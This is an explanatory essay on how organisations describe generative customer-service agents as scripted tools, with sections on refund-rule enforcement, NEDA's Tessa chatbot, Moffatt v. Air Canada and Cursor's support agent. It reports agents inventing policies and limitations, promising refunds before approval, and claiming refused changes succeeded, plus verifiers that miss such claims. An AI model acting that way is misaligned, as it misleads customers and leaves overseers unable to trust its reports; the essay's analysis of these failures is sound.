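# How deployers describe generative AI agents as scripted tools, and what that hides

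## Scripted and generative systems, and where a rule can be enforced

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers the public, in text or speech, on behalf of an organisation. Older chatbots send replies that staff wrote in advance. Many newer ones use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text, which writes each reply during the conversation. Some newer chatbots can also take actions such as cancelling an order or paying a refund.

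The organisations that put these systems in front of users, here called deployers, often describe generative systems in words that suit scripted ones. They call a system rule-based or say that it works within strict parameters, which is sometimes accurate. In other cases the "rule" is a sentence in the model's instructions, which the model usually follows but can break. The difference matters to a customer deciding whether to rely on an answer, and to a regulator deciding how closely to supervise a product. The deployer may not know which kind of rule it has either, since it often buys the system from the vendor that builds or supplies it.

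### How a scripted chatbot works

A scripted (or rule-based) chatbot can send only replies that someone wrote in advance. It selects a reply using fixed rules or a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. In a chatbot, the categories are "intents", the things a customer might want, such as tracking an order or returning an item.

Suppose a customer types "can I still send this kettle back?" The classifier scores the sentence against every intent and picks the best match, here "return an item". That intent opens a decision tree. The program asks for the order number, looks up the purchase date, and takes one branch if the purchase is recent and another if not. Each branch ends in a stored reply. If no intent scores well enough, the program offers a menu or a transfer to a human.

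Telephone menus work on the same principle. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, describe interactive voice response, the "press 1 for billing" system, as a static decision tree that secures compliance at the cost of flexibility and a good deal of customer frustration. (They work at Observe.AI, which supplies AI agents to call centres.)

A scripted system can contain machine learning, because its classifier usually learns from examples. If the classifier misclassifies a question, the system may give the wrong reply, but that reply still comes from a list that staff can read in full.

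### How a generative agent works

A generative agent has no such list. An LLM writes the replies and may also choose actions. At each turn, the software around the model assembles one long text. It begins with the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, such as the agent's name and tone, the refund policy, and topics to avoid. The customer normally does not see this prompt. The conversation so far comes next. Many deployers also add retrieved text, meaning passages a search program has just fetched from their documents because they resemble the customer's question.

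The model uses all this to calculate a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. The same question can produce different replies because of this draw, which engineers call sampling. The procedure does not itself check the finished sentence against the policy, so the model can produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its sources.

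The model acts through tool calls. The deployer gives it a list of tools with a description of each. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as "issue refund, order 4417, $60". Software outside the model reads the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns the result as text. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a support desk with seven such tools, including ones that look up an order, check whether it is eligible for a refund and pay the refund. Because the model only writes the request, a deployer can put a check between the request and the action.

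### Hybrid systems, and what a chat window shows

Hybrid systems combine scripted and generative parts. Balaji and colleagues built one and compared it with a purely prompted agent. The prompted agent received a whole business procedure as a long set of if-then statements, together with every tool. In the hybrid, the procedure was a graph of steps, and the model received only the current step and its tools. After each tool call, ordinary code used the result to select the next step. In a loan application, for example, the model could phrase its questions freely, but code controlled whether the risk assessment came before the approval. The hybrid followed the procedures more reliably. Salesforce's Agent Script is a similar commercial product.

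All of these can look identical to a customer. "We can't refund purchases after 30 days" reads the same whether software fetched it from a table or a model just composed it. Repeating the question gives only weak evidence. A generative agent tends to vary its wording, but a deployer can turn the randomness down, and a scripted bot can hold several versions of one reply.

Asking the bot about its own rules is an unreliable check, and the answer can mislead. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reproduces a test conversation in which a billing agent, running on the model Kimi-K2.5, refused to open a dispute. It told the customer, "This isn't a policy I'm applying; it's a technical limitation." The agent had made up this limitation, which the policy facts in the test did not support.

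### One refund rule in six places

Suppose a shop's policy is "no refund after 30 days" and a customer wants a refund for a kettle bought 41 days ago. The rule governs both what the customer is told and whether the shop pays the refund. A deployer can enforce it in six places, and these differ a lot in which of the two they control.

In the scripted version, staff write and store a refusal, and the decision tree sends it whenever the order is too old. This guarantees that the customer sees approved wording. It fails when the program picks the wrong reply or when nobody keeps the right one up to date. The classifier may mistake a complaint about a faulty kettle, which the shop might have to treat differently, for a change of mind. The shop may also extend its window to 60 days and forget to edit the text.

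Deployers of generative agents commonly begin with a prompted rule, which is the same sentence placed in the system prompt. It makes a refusal on day 41 more likely but does not guarantee one. The model may miscount the days, accept a customer's claim that the kettle arrived last week, or stop refusing after a long argument. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested airline agents whose policy appeared only in the system prompt. The agents sometimes failed to refuse requests that the policy ruled out and sometimes failed to complete changes that it allowed. Balaji and colleagues found that their prompted agent often continued when a required input was missing or an earlier step had failed.

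Retrieval grounding gives the model the refund page so that it answers from the current text instead of from general patterns in its training data about how shops behave. It guarantees only that the right passage is in front of the model if the search works. The search may instead fetch the page on holiday returns, or the model may read the right page and add an exception that isn't there. The documents can also be wrong. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) planted false statements in the files of a simulated company, including one that a customer's open tickets were on hold and did not count. Their agents fetched records through tools, which is similar to retrieval. For each of three document systems, the planted statements misled the models in 42 or 43 of 57 runs.

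A verifier is a second model or program that checks a reply or an action before it takes effect. In Kang and colleagues' version, an LLM reads the conversation, the policy and the agent's proposed action. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes the action or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. It is instructed to trust only what tool results confirm, so the customer's word about when the kettle arrived should not count. The verifier catches many errors, but it is still an LLM following a prompt, and Kang and colleagues write that it "raises but does not guarantee policy adherence".

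Their verifier also checks only actions that change data, so it does not catch an agent that promises a refund in words without calling a tool. Checking the replies as well may not be enough. Mohammadi added invented promises to otherwise correct refund conversations and gave the full record to an LLM judge with instructions to check each step. The judge caught every skipped eligibility check. Of four invented promises, it flagged one every time and the other three once in 42 cases. The test used one fairly small model to review the conversations afterwards, and a stronger one might do better.

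The fifth place is the refund tool. With a code-enforced rule, the tool looks up the order date in the shop's database, subtracts it from today's date and refuses if the result is more than 30. Whatever the model writes, and however persuasive the customer is, no refund leaves through that tool on day 41. This is the strongest guarantee of the six about money, but it depends on several details:

- The check has to be inside the tool. In Mohammadi's simulation the agent has a separate tool for checking eligibility and written orders to use it, but the refund tool pays whether or not the agent did so, "exactly as a real payments API would".
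- The tool has to find the date for itself. Balaji and colleagues saw agents fill in tool requests with example values from the tool's description, so that a customer's credit score of 720 became 700. If the model supplies the purchase date, a flawless check can approve a wrong date.
- Every other route to the money needs the same check. An agent that cannot refund the kettle may still be able to issue a voucher for the same amount.

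Code also cannot express every rule. Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in an airline's policy and found that 29 depended on the conversation or on earlier tool results, such as whether the customer had confirmed the booking after seeing a summary. An agent may send the same booking request whether or not the customer has confirmed. A check that reads only the request treats both cases the same, so it either blocks a confirmed booking or allows an unconfirmed one.

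They also quantify how much error a check adds by ignoring the history. Let *p* be the probability that a request complies with the policy, given the full history. Under squared error, the added error equals the average variance of *p* among histories that lead to the same request. For the plain 30-day limit, that variance is essentially zero because the order date determines whether the request complies. The limit is therefore an excellent candidate for code, unless it has exceptions. In the airline tests, code guards that had no access to the conversation blocked so many legitimate changes that two of the three agents did worse overall with them than without.

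The last option is human approval, in which the agent can only file a request and an employee decides. This guarantees a person the chance to refuse a payment, as long as the software gives the agent no other way to make one. It fails when the employee approves everything in the queue or sees only the agent's own summary of the case. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a conversation in which a customer asked for an $899 refund from a support agent that could refund up to $500. The agent correctly opened a ticket for a human billing administrator, but before anyone had looked at it, the agent told the customer that the administrator would review the ticket "and process the refund within one business day".

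### When the payment stops and the promise does not

As that last exchange suggests, code on the refund tool can control whether money is sent, but not what the model tells the customer. On day 41, the tool can refuse the refund and the model can still write "your refund is on its way".

Sadon and colleagues tested for something very close to this. They placed a gateway between 19 models and a set of simulated business systems. In most tasks, the gateway refused every change and returned an error stating that nothing had changed. One task asked the agent to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that the record was up to date. In 10 of 57 runs, the model told the clinic that the record was up to date even though the correction had been refused. Across all tasks, 290 of 2,304 completed runs contained a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the model reported a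 refused change as done. In another task, about a refund after an outage, one model told the customer that Finance had approved the full amount, although the model had never contacted Finance. Every model made false claims, but the rates do not carry over to an ordinary help desk, because the tasks were built to encourage such claims and the study was run by Eon, which sells the simulator.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this "false success", meaning that the agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system does not match. This can happen even when no tool call has been refused. *Empty Commitments* (2026) gave four open-weight models (models anyone can download) requests they had no tools to carry out. The models promised to carry out the request anyway in 37.2% of responses, and said they had already done so in a further 8.7%.

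*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), however, found that agents report a failure honestly when the software returns an explicit error, and that most fabrication happens when nothing in the input states that the tool failed. This can be reconciled with the allergy task, where the error was explicit and the model did not make the false claim in 47 of the 57 runs. In the other ten, a user had asked it to announce success, and it did so despite the error message.

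Deployers can narrow the gap. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found false reports of success after a tool failure in 22.8% of responses under ordinary instructions. Instructing the model to be transparent cut this to 9.3%, and requiring it to set out the evidence in a fixed structure cut it to 0.8%. Sadon and colleagues advise deployers to log tool results outside the model and check the system after an agent reports a change. In a stricter, hybrid design, software sends a stored confirmation when the refund tool reports success and a stored refusal when it does not, and blocks anything the model writes about the outcome. A deployer who has built such a system can fairly claim that the rule covers both the refund and what the customer is told about it.

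### What deployers' phrases imply

Deployers rarely describe their systems at this level of detail. They use a handful of stock phrases, some of which point to a mechanism.

| Phrase | Mechanism it implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Rule-based" | Fixed rules choose among stored replies | Whether the speaker means that, or means that an LLM has rules in its prompt |
| "Deterministic" | The same input always leads to the same result | Which part is deterministic: the order of steps, the checks on tools or the wording |
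| "Grounded in our content" | Retrieval grounding | Whether anything compares the reply with the retrieved passages |
| "Guardrails" | None in particular | Whether the limit is a prompt, a filter, a verifier or code |
| "Within strict parameters" | None | What the parameters are, and what happens when the model exceeds them |

Of the five terms, only "rule-based" describes a whole system in its ordinary technical sense. A deployer who uses it in that sense is saying that the system cannot compose a reply.

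A description of a system as "deterministic" needs to specify which part is deterministic. In the hybrid that Balaji and colleagues built, the choice of the next step is deterministic but the wording is not, so a vendor could truthfully call such a product deterministic even though its replies can still contain made-up promises. Repeatability also doesn't make an answer right, since a model that gives the same reply every time will repeat any mistake in it.

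The terms "guardrails" and "within strict parameters" don't specify how a rule is enforced. "Guardrails" can refer to very different mechanisms, as the systems surveyed by Kang and colleagues show. Llama Guard is a model that sorts messages into categories of harmful content. NeMo Guardrails steers a conversation along flows that a developer scripts. ToolGuard runs Python code on the details of a tool call. Llama Guard would let a refund on day 41 through because nothing about it is harmful, while ToolGuard could stop it. "Within strict parameters" is even vaguer and could describe a rule placed in any of the six places above, including a single sentence in a prompt.

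### Erica, an assistant whose owner says it is not generative

Some deployers, such as Bank of America, do name the mechanism. The bank's assistant, Erica, has been in its mobile app since 2018. Bank of America (2026) counted 20.6 million users and nearly 700 million interactions over the previous year.

The bank's customer page, Bank of America's *Erica®, your virtual financial assistant, is here for you*, was explicit as of June 2026. It describes the technology as natural language processing and adds "(not generative AI or large language models)". Erica works out what the customer wants and selects a response "from a pre-defined set of answers". (The same passage describes the language processing as "grounded in machine learning", where "grounded" has nothing to do with retrieval.)

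Descriptions of how the system works fit that wording. Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025) reports a library of more than 700 responses and over 75,000 updates since launch. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, which draws on demonstrations and interviews with seven executives, reports that each of more than 700 intents leads to a curated, rule-based answer or workflow. When a customer types a request to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch, Erica recognises a likely payment through Zelle, a US transfer service. It finds Jorge in the contact list, fills in the amount and memo, and shows the customer the result to confirm. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, told the magazine that even a 2% rate of wrong answers would be too high. These accounts all come from the bank, but they are specific and consistent with one another.

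*Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that the bank started Erica with open-source tools including BERT, a 2018 language model that shares its basic architecture with today's LLMs. This does not make the bank's description false, because whether a system is generative depends more on what the model does in it than on the model's architecture. BERT-type models are good at classifying text, and a system that uses one to pick an intent still sends a reply that a person wrote.

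Because Erica is scripted, the bank can list in advance the answers that Erica may select. Erica can still select a wrong one. The bank says on its page that responses are based on the most likely match to the question, and it asks customers to report wrong responses.

The description applies only to the customer assistant, not to the whole Erica brand. In July 2026 Bank of America (2026) announced generative features for EricaAssist, a tool that more than 18,000 of its customer service representatives use during calls. It summarises why a client is calling and recommends next steps, with an employee between the model and the client. American Banker also reported that the bank was testing generative AI to draft answers for Ask Merrill, another staff tool on the same technology, with people reviewing the drafts before use. The customer assistant may change too. Lazzaro describes a second-generation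 platform that the bank built in 2025 to support newer models, and Donoghue (2026), in *AI gives Bank of America ‘places to go we haven’t gone’*, reports plans to put AI agents into more of the platforms that clients use. If those plans include Erica, the bank will have to rewrite its customer page.

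## Tessa: a scripted health chatbot that gained a generative feature

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, relied on a vendor, Cass, for its chatbot, Tessa, whereas Bank of America runs Erica itself and so should notice when its description of Erica goes out of date. Tessa was scripted when researchers tested it and when NEDA put it on its website in February 2022. Later that year, Cass added a feature that could compose answers. NEDA kept describing Tessa as scripted until the end of May 2023, when Tessa gave a woman with a history of anorexia a calorie target for losing weight.

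### How the original Tessa worked

Researchers already had an online prevention course, Student Bodies, which drew on cognitive behavioural therapy. It worked better when a human moderator guided the participants, but moderators were too expensive for a large audience. With 2018 funding from NEDA, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led a team that turned the course into a chatbot. X2AI, which later renamed itself Cass, supplied the platform.

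*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa's design. The course, called Body Positive, had an introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, on subjects such as media images, healthy eating and bingeing. Tessa asked a question, the user typed an answer, and Tessa sent a reply that the team had written. A classifier on X2AI's platform labeled each answer positive, negative or unsure, so the team could store a different reply for each. The platform also came with a crisis module, triggered by phrases such as "hurting myself", and a function for handling questions, triggered by a question mark.

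Tessa's scripted replies sometimes praised harmful statements. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy-eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and the stored reply invited the user to "pat yourself on the back". Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa replied that it was awesome she could recognise such a moment. The team found these exchanges by reading transcripts. Over six months, seven reviewers read up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, along with Tessa's replies, in at most 60 hours altogether. They replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording, but the new reply to "Don't eat" still did not address the user's plan not to eat. They found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user comments that arrived after March 10, 2020.

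Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* that Tessa was never truly rule-based, citing replies like these and the classifier. But a scripted chatbot can use a classifier, and people had written all the bad replies in advance. Chan and colleagues use "hybrid model" to mean that Tessa was a rule-based chatbot with some AI features, such as the classifier, not one that writes its own text.

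### The randomised trial

The team then tested the course in a randomised trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). The researchers assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the groups had 352 and 348 women, and the average age was 21.

Concern about weight and shape fell more in the Tessa group, by about a fifth of a standard deviation at three months (d = −0.20) and at six (d = −0.19), which is a small effect by the usual convention. A broader measure of eating-disorder symptoms also favoured Tessa at three months (d = −0.29) but not at six. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or how far the women had absorbed the ideal of thinness. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high with Tessa at three months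 (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 4.11) and 2.13 times as high at six (1.26 to 3.59).

This is decent evidence that the scripted course was better than nothing for women at risk. Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who sits on NEDA's research advisory council, told MDedge that the design was "very preliminary", because comparing Tessa with a waiting list doesn't show how it compares with other treatments. NEDA also helped fund the trial. Tessa moved to NEDA's website about two months after publication, which Fitzsimmons-Craft called the fastest translation of research into practice she had ever seen.

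### The upgrade

The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) reports that Cass ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge from the start and added the AI component later in 2022. Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, said the company had rolled it out to its chatbots generally, including Tessa. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Rauws describes a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature" that uses generative AI.

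A vendor would understandably want such a feature, because the original Tessa was weakest at handling unexpected questions and could at best reply with a line like "I don't have an answer to that yet". The upgrade may just have put a language model behind the platform's existing function for questions, although Cass's public statements are not that detailed. The scripted course seems to have stayed in place alongside it. One tester, quoted in a report held by the AI Incident Database, got advice about specific foods, asked whether it would help with weight loss, and then received the standard text about Body Positive.

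Rauws told the Journal that the feature used only authoritative sources and that its answers came with disclaimers. Both may be true, but neither would have prevented the weight-loss advice. Losing one to two pounds a week is conventional advice for people who need to lose weight, so the model may have reproduced its sources accurately. The advice was wrong for people with eating disorders, which is why the designers had kept it out of the script.

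### May 2023

In March 2023 NEDA told the staff of its telephone and online helpline, who had just unionised, that it would close the service and move to Tessa. It later denied that Tessa was a replacement. When the news became public in late May, NEDA reassured reporters that Tessa was scripted. In Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023), a spokesperson called Tessa "a rule-based, guided conversation" that follows "predetermined pathways". Another spokesperson, Sarah Chase, said in Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline to Replace Human Staff With AI Chatbot*, "It can't go off script." *Can a chatbot help people with eating disorders*, a radio report by Wells broadcast nationally on May 24, said that Tessa had only a limited number of possible responses. By then the generative feature had been live for at least several months.

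Reporters who tried Tessa found nothing to contradict this. It did not respond when Gizmodo's reporter typed "I hate my body" and "I want to be thin so badly", and a message about self-harm set off the old crisis script. Vice's reporter got only a greeting. They may have missed the feature because it was for questions and they mostly typed statements. But that cannot fully explain it, because Scripps News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* reports that the psychologist Alexis Conason told Tessa she hated her body and wanted help, and got a reply about losing weight in a healthy way.

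Sharon Maxwell, an eating-disorder consultant who had had an eating disorder herself, asked Tessa whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder", according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*. Tessa said yes and recommended a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day, to lose one to two pounds a week, and a limit of 2,000 calories a day. When Conason asked how many calories she would need to cut, Tessa gave the same deficit and weekly loss, according to The Washington Times (2023).

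NEDA's first reaction was disbelief. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that Chase accused Maxwell online of promoting "a flat out lie", then briefly apologised and deleted the comments once Maxwell posted screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than a day after it received the screenshots.

### Who knew about the change

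The main statements about Tessa fit together poorly, partly because the speakers had different versions of it in mind.

| Speaker | Statement | How it fits Tessa in May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, lead designer | By design, "it couldn't go off the rails" | True of the version her team built and tested, but not of the one then running |
| Liz Thompson, chief executive of NEDA | Tessa was a "closed product" | Untrue, though Thompson says that NEDA believed it |
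| Liz Thompson | NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them | Cass says the contract covered the change |
| Michiel Rauws, chief executive of Cass | The change was part of NEDA's contract | NEDA says the arrangement left no room for generative features |

Thompson used the phrase "closed product" in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), where she also blamed "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". These explanations cannot both be right, because no trick could have made a closed system send weight-loss advice that, as Thompson said, Tessa's designers would never have scripted. Maxwell's questions were also ordinary for a visitor to an eating-disorder website.

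Cass was slow to correct the description. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Thompson quotes Rauws as still trying to work out "how a closed system allowed this type of content". In The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), Rauws says that some of Cass's chatbots have generative AI but does not say whether Tessa was one of them. He confirmed in the following days that it was. Fitzsimmons-Craft, who was no longer involved in Tessa's development, had to infer the change from Maxwell's transcripts. She told Scripps News that the cause looked like a bug or "a feature turned on that allowed some ChatGPT-like functionality".

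The dispute over the contract remains open because neither side has publicly cited the wording it relies on. Both could be telling the truth if the contract let the vendor update its platform without explaining each change. NEDA could then have agreed to upgrades in general without hearing of this one. Requiring the vendor to tell customers about such changes would have prevented the argument.

They also disagree about an event in early 2023. Rauws says NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that fell outside its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. He has given no details, citing user privacy, and Thompson says she does not know which event he means. If Rauws is right, NEDA had seen output from the feature months before Maxwell did, though it may not have recognised the answer as generated.

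### The "healthy snacks" complaint

An earlier complaint makes it harder to blame generative AI alone. In October 2022, NEDA forwarded screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder nonprofit. Tessa had urged her to choose a healthy snack such as fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". Sorting foods into good and bad can be harmful for people at risk of an eating disorder.

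Rauws says the text was "pre-scripted language" and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it and it was not part of the program they designed. Both accounts could be true if the text came from Cass's wider platform, which had supplied ready-made modules from the beginning, but nobody has confirmed that. The text could also have come from the generative feature, since Cass added it sometime in 2022, although Rauws rules this out.

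Either way, NEDA's description was already wrong by October. If the text was generated, Tessa was no longer rule-based. If it was scripted, Tessa was sending health advice that its expert designers had never seen, and "rule-based" had been reassuring because experts wrote the rules. Ostroff thought the distinction made no difference to the reader: "It doesn't matter if it's rule-based [AI] or generative, it's all fat-phobic."

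Whether a bad answer was scripted or generated affects how it can be repaired. Cass removed the snack text quickly, and once a line is out of a script the program cannot send it again. Correcting one generated answer does not prevent the generative feature from producing another bad one. By Rauws's own account, Cass had already fixed one bad answer from the feature early in 2023, and the weight-loss advice followed in May.

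### Why 5,200 users did not reveal the change

NEDA found Tessa's record reassuring. Thompson told the Journal that 5,200 people had used it before the holiday weekend at the end of May without complaints to NEDA. Her first statements had put the number at more than 2,500. The claim that there were no complaints is literally false, because NEDA had itself forwarded Ostroff's screenshots. Even a record without complaints would have shown little, for several reasons.

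The total appears to cover everyone who has used Tessa since February 2022, including people who used it before the upgrade and could not have received a generated answer. Many later users probably followed the course and never asked the sort of question that led to one.

Users who got weight-loss advice may have seen no reason to object. Maxwell said that it "might sound benign to the general listener", and a person with an eating disorder may welcome it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the 5,200 users, or 52 people, received such advice, and that each had a 1% chance of complaining. The probability that NEDA would receive no complaints is then 0.99^52, or about 59%.

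The kind of person using Tessa changed in late May. News about the helpline increased traffic by 600%, and many of the new users were testing Tessa with questions about dieting. Cass counted about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the weekend, or 0.1%. That rate depends heavily on what people asked, so the share of weight-loss questions that got a harmful answer would be more useful. Neither NEDA nor Cass gave that figure.

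Reading the transcripts would have been more informative than waiting for complaints. Chan and colleagues had recommended regular review even of a finished program, because changes can introduce unexpected problems. Their reviewers covered 4,000 to 5,000 lines in two hours or less, so one person could have read the weekend's traffic in about 10 to 13 hours. A computer could have found the change sooner by comparing Tessa's messages with the stored script, allowing for details such as the user's name. This would have caught the first generated answer, whether or not it was harmful.

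### Evidence about a version that was no longer running

Most of what people said about Tessa in May 2023 had once been accurate. Even after the failure, Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reported that Tessa "wasn't built using generative AI". That is correct about how the researchers built it but misleading about what it could do by then.

The trial's results were published in December 2021, before the upgrade, so they don't reflect the generative feature. NEDA's spokesperson nevertheless cited a test on 700 women in the same statement to Vice that described Tessa as rule-based, and dated the test from November 2021 "through 2023". Those dates cannot be right for the published trial. Sharp and colleagues warn that results from a rule-based chatbot may not hold for one that uses AI, and that results from an AI chatbot may not hold after an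 upgrade.

Even after the upgrade, a user who kept to the eight conversations in 2023 may have received much the same course as the women in the trial, and could reasonably have hoped for a similar benefit. But the claim that Tessa could not go off script covered every reply the system could send, so a single feature that composed text made it false, even if almost nobody used that feature.

NEDA also directed people to Tessa for whom even the scripted version had not been tested in a trial. The researchers had designed the course for women at risk of an eating disorder and referred those who already had one elsewhere. But in 2023 NEDA was steering people towards Tessa as it closed a helpline that served many who were already ill.

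After the failure, NEDA said Tessa would return only as the rule-based program its designers had intended, and only after NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all of its content. Washington University has since moved to a different chatbot and a different group of users, adolescents. Power, a directory of clinical trials, lists a new 400-person study there of an eating-disorder prevention program that runs on a chatbot from another company, Wysa.

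## Air Canada and Cursor: company policies that did not exist

NEDA kept describing Tessa as scripted after part of it had become generative. By contrast, the airline's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known legal case about a chatbot, was probably scripted, though lawyers and journalists often cite the case as one in which an AI model made up a refund policy. A better example of a model inventing a policy is from April 2025, when the AI support agent for Cursor, a coding tool, told a customer about a rule that the company did not have.

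### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the reply, which allowed customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" to apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, using a refund form.

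The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page where Air Canada said the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). An Air Canada employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt applied on November 17, and Air Canada would not pay. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

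### How the tribunal decided

The Civil Resolution Tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written evidence. Moffatt had not named a legal ground, so Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must prove five things:

1. The company owed the claimant a duty of care.
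2. It made a statement that was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. The claimant lost something as a result.

The dispute was mostly about negligence and reliance. Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care as a service provider, and its representative had conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading.

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and he called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity claim was his paraphrase, but later accounts often attribute it to the airline. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), for instance, reports that Air Canada said the chatbot was responsible for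 its own statements. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot".

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. For its third argument, Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy of them.

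The tribunal worked out that the two flights should have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate, with taxes and charges, and that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36. It awarded the difference of $650.88 in damages. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. (The decision contains two small errors of addition. The tickets come to $1,640.36, and the corrected price of the outbound flight is $464.23 rather than $474.23. Without these errors the damages would have been $670.88.)

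Rivers found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he had no evidence about how the airline wrote, tested or maintained it. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, suggests that Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the message was wrong but not negligent. So *Moffatt* does not make a deployer liable for every false answer, and as a small-claims decision it carries little weight as precedent.

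### Was Air Canada's chatbot generative?

The decision does not establish whether the chatbot was a decision tree or an LLM. In paragraph 14, Rivers recorded that Air Canada "did not provide any information about the nature of its chatbot". He instead used a general definition that fits both, an automated system that gives a person information in response to prompts and input.

The best evidence comes from outside the case and suggests that the chatbot was scripted. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an Air Canada spokesperson says the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available". Sookman later added this statement to his analysis, writing that if it is accurate, the decision affirms long-standing law on programmed computers and offers no insight into how courts will treat AI.

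The date fits too, since Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but this proves little on its own because developers could already build on earlier language models such as GPT-3. The reply linked to the relevant page and named the correct form, as one would expect of a message written by staff, although a generative agent could have done the same. Nobody has established how the error arose. An employee may have misunderstood the policy, or the reply may have been out of date. The spokesperson's statement is short and gives no technical detail, but it is still the better evidence because the decision contains none for the opposite view.

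The other version is still repeated. In *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), the head of a security company lists Air Canada's "AI chatbot" among those that hallucinate. PYMNTS uses the case to illustrate "confabulation", where a system fills a gap in its knowledge with something plausible. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) also treats it as a case about an AI chatbot, although its legal point, that a company cannot detach itself from its chatbot, does not depend on the chatbot being AI.

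The mistake matters most when someone cites the case as evidence about technology. The case is poor evidence that LLMs invent policies, but it may well be evidence that scripted chatbots can give false answers that cost customers money. It is more reliable as a legal example, because Rivers reached his result without knowing what kind of system the chatbot was. Courts had reached similar results long before chatbots. Sookman cites a 1972 US appeal decision that held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal issued by its pre-programmed computer.

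### Cursor's "Sam"

There is no such doubt about Cursor, an AI code editor made by the startup Anysphere. In April 2025 a user found that logging in on one computer ended the session on another, and emailed support. "Sam" soon replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

The user did not suspect that Sam was an AI agent, according to Ars Technica's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). When the user described the problem on Reddit, other customers took the email as official confirmation that the policy had changed. Programmers often work on several computers, and some customers said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

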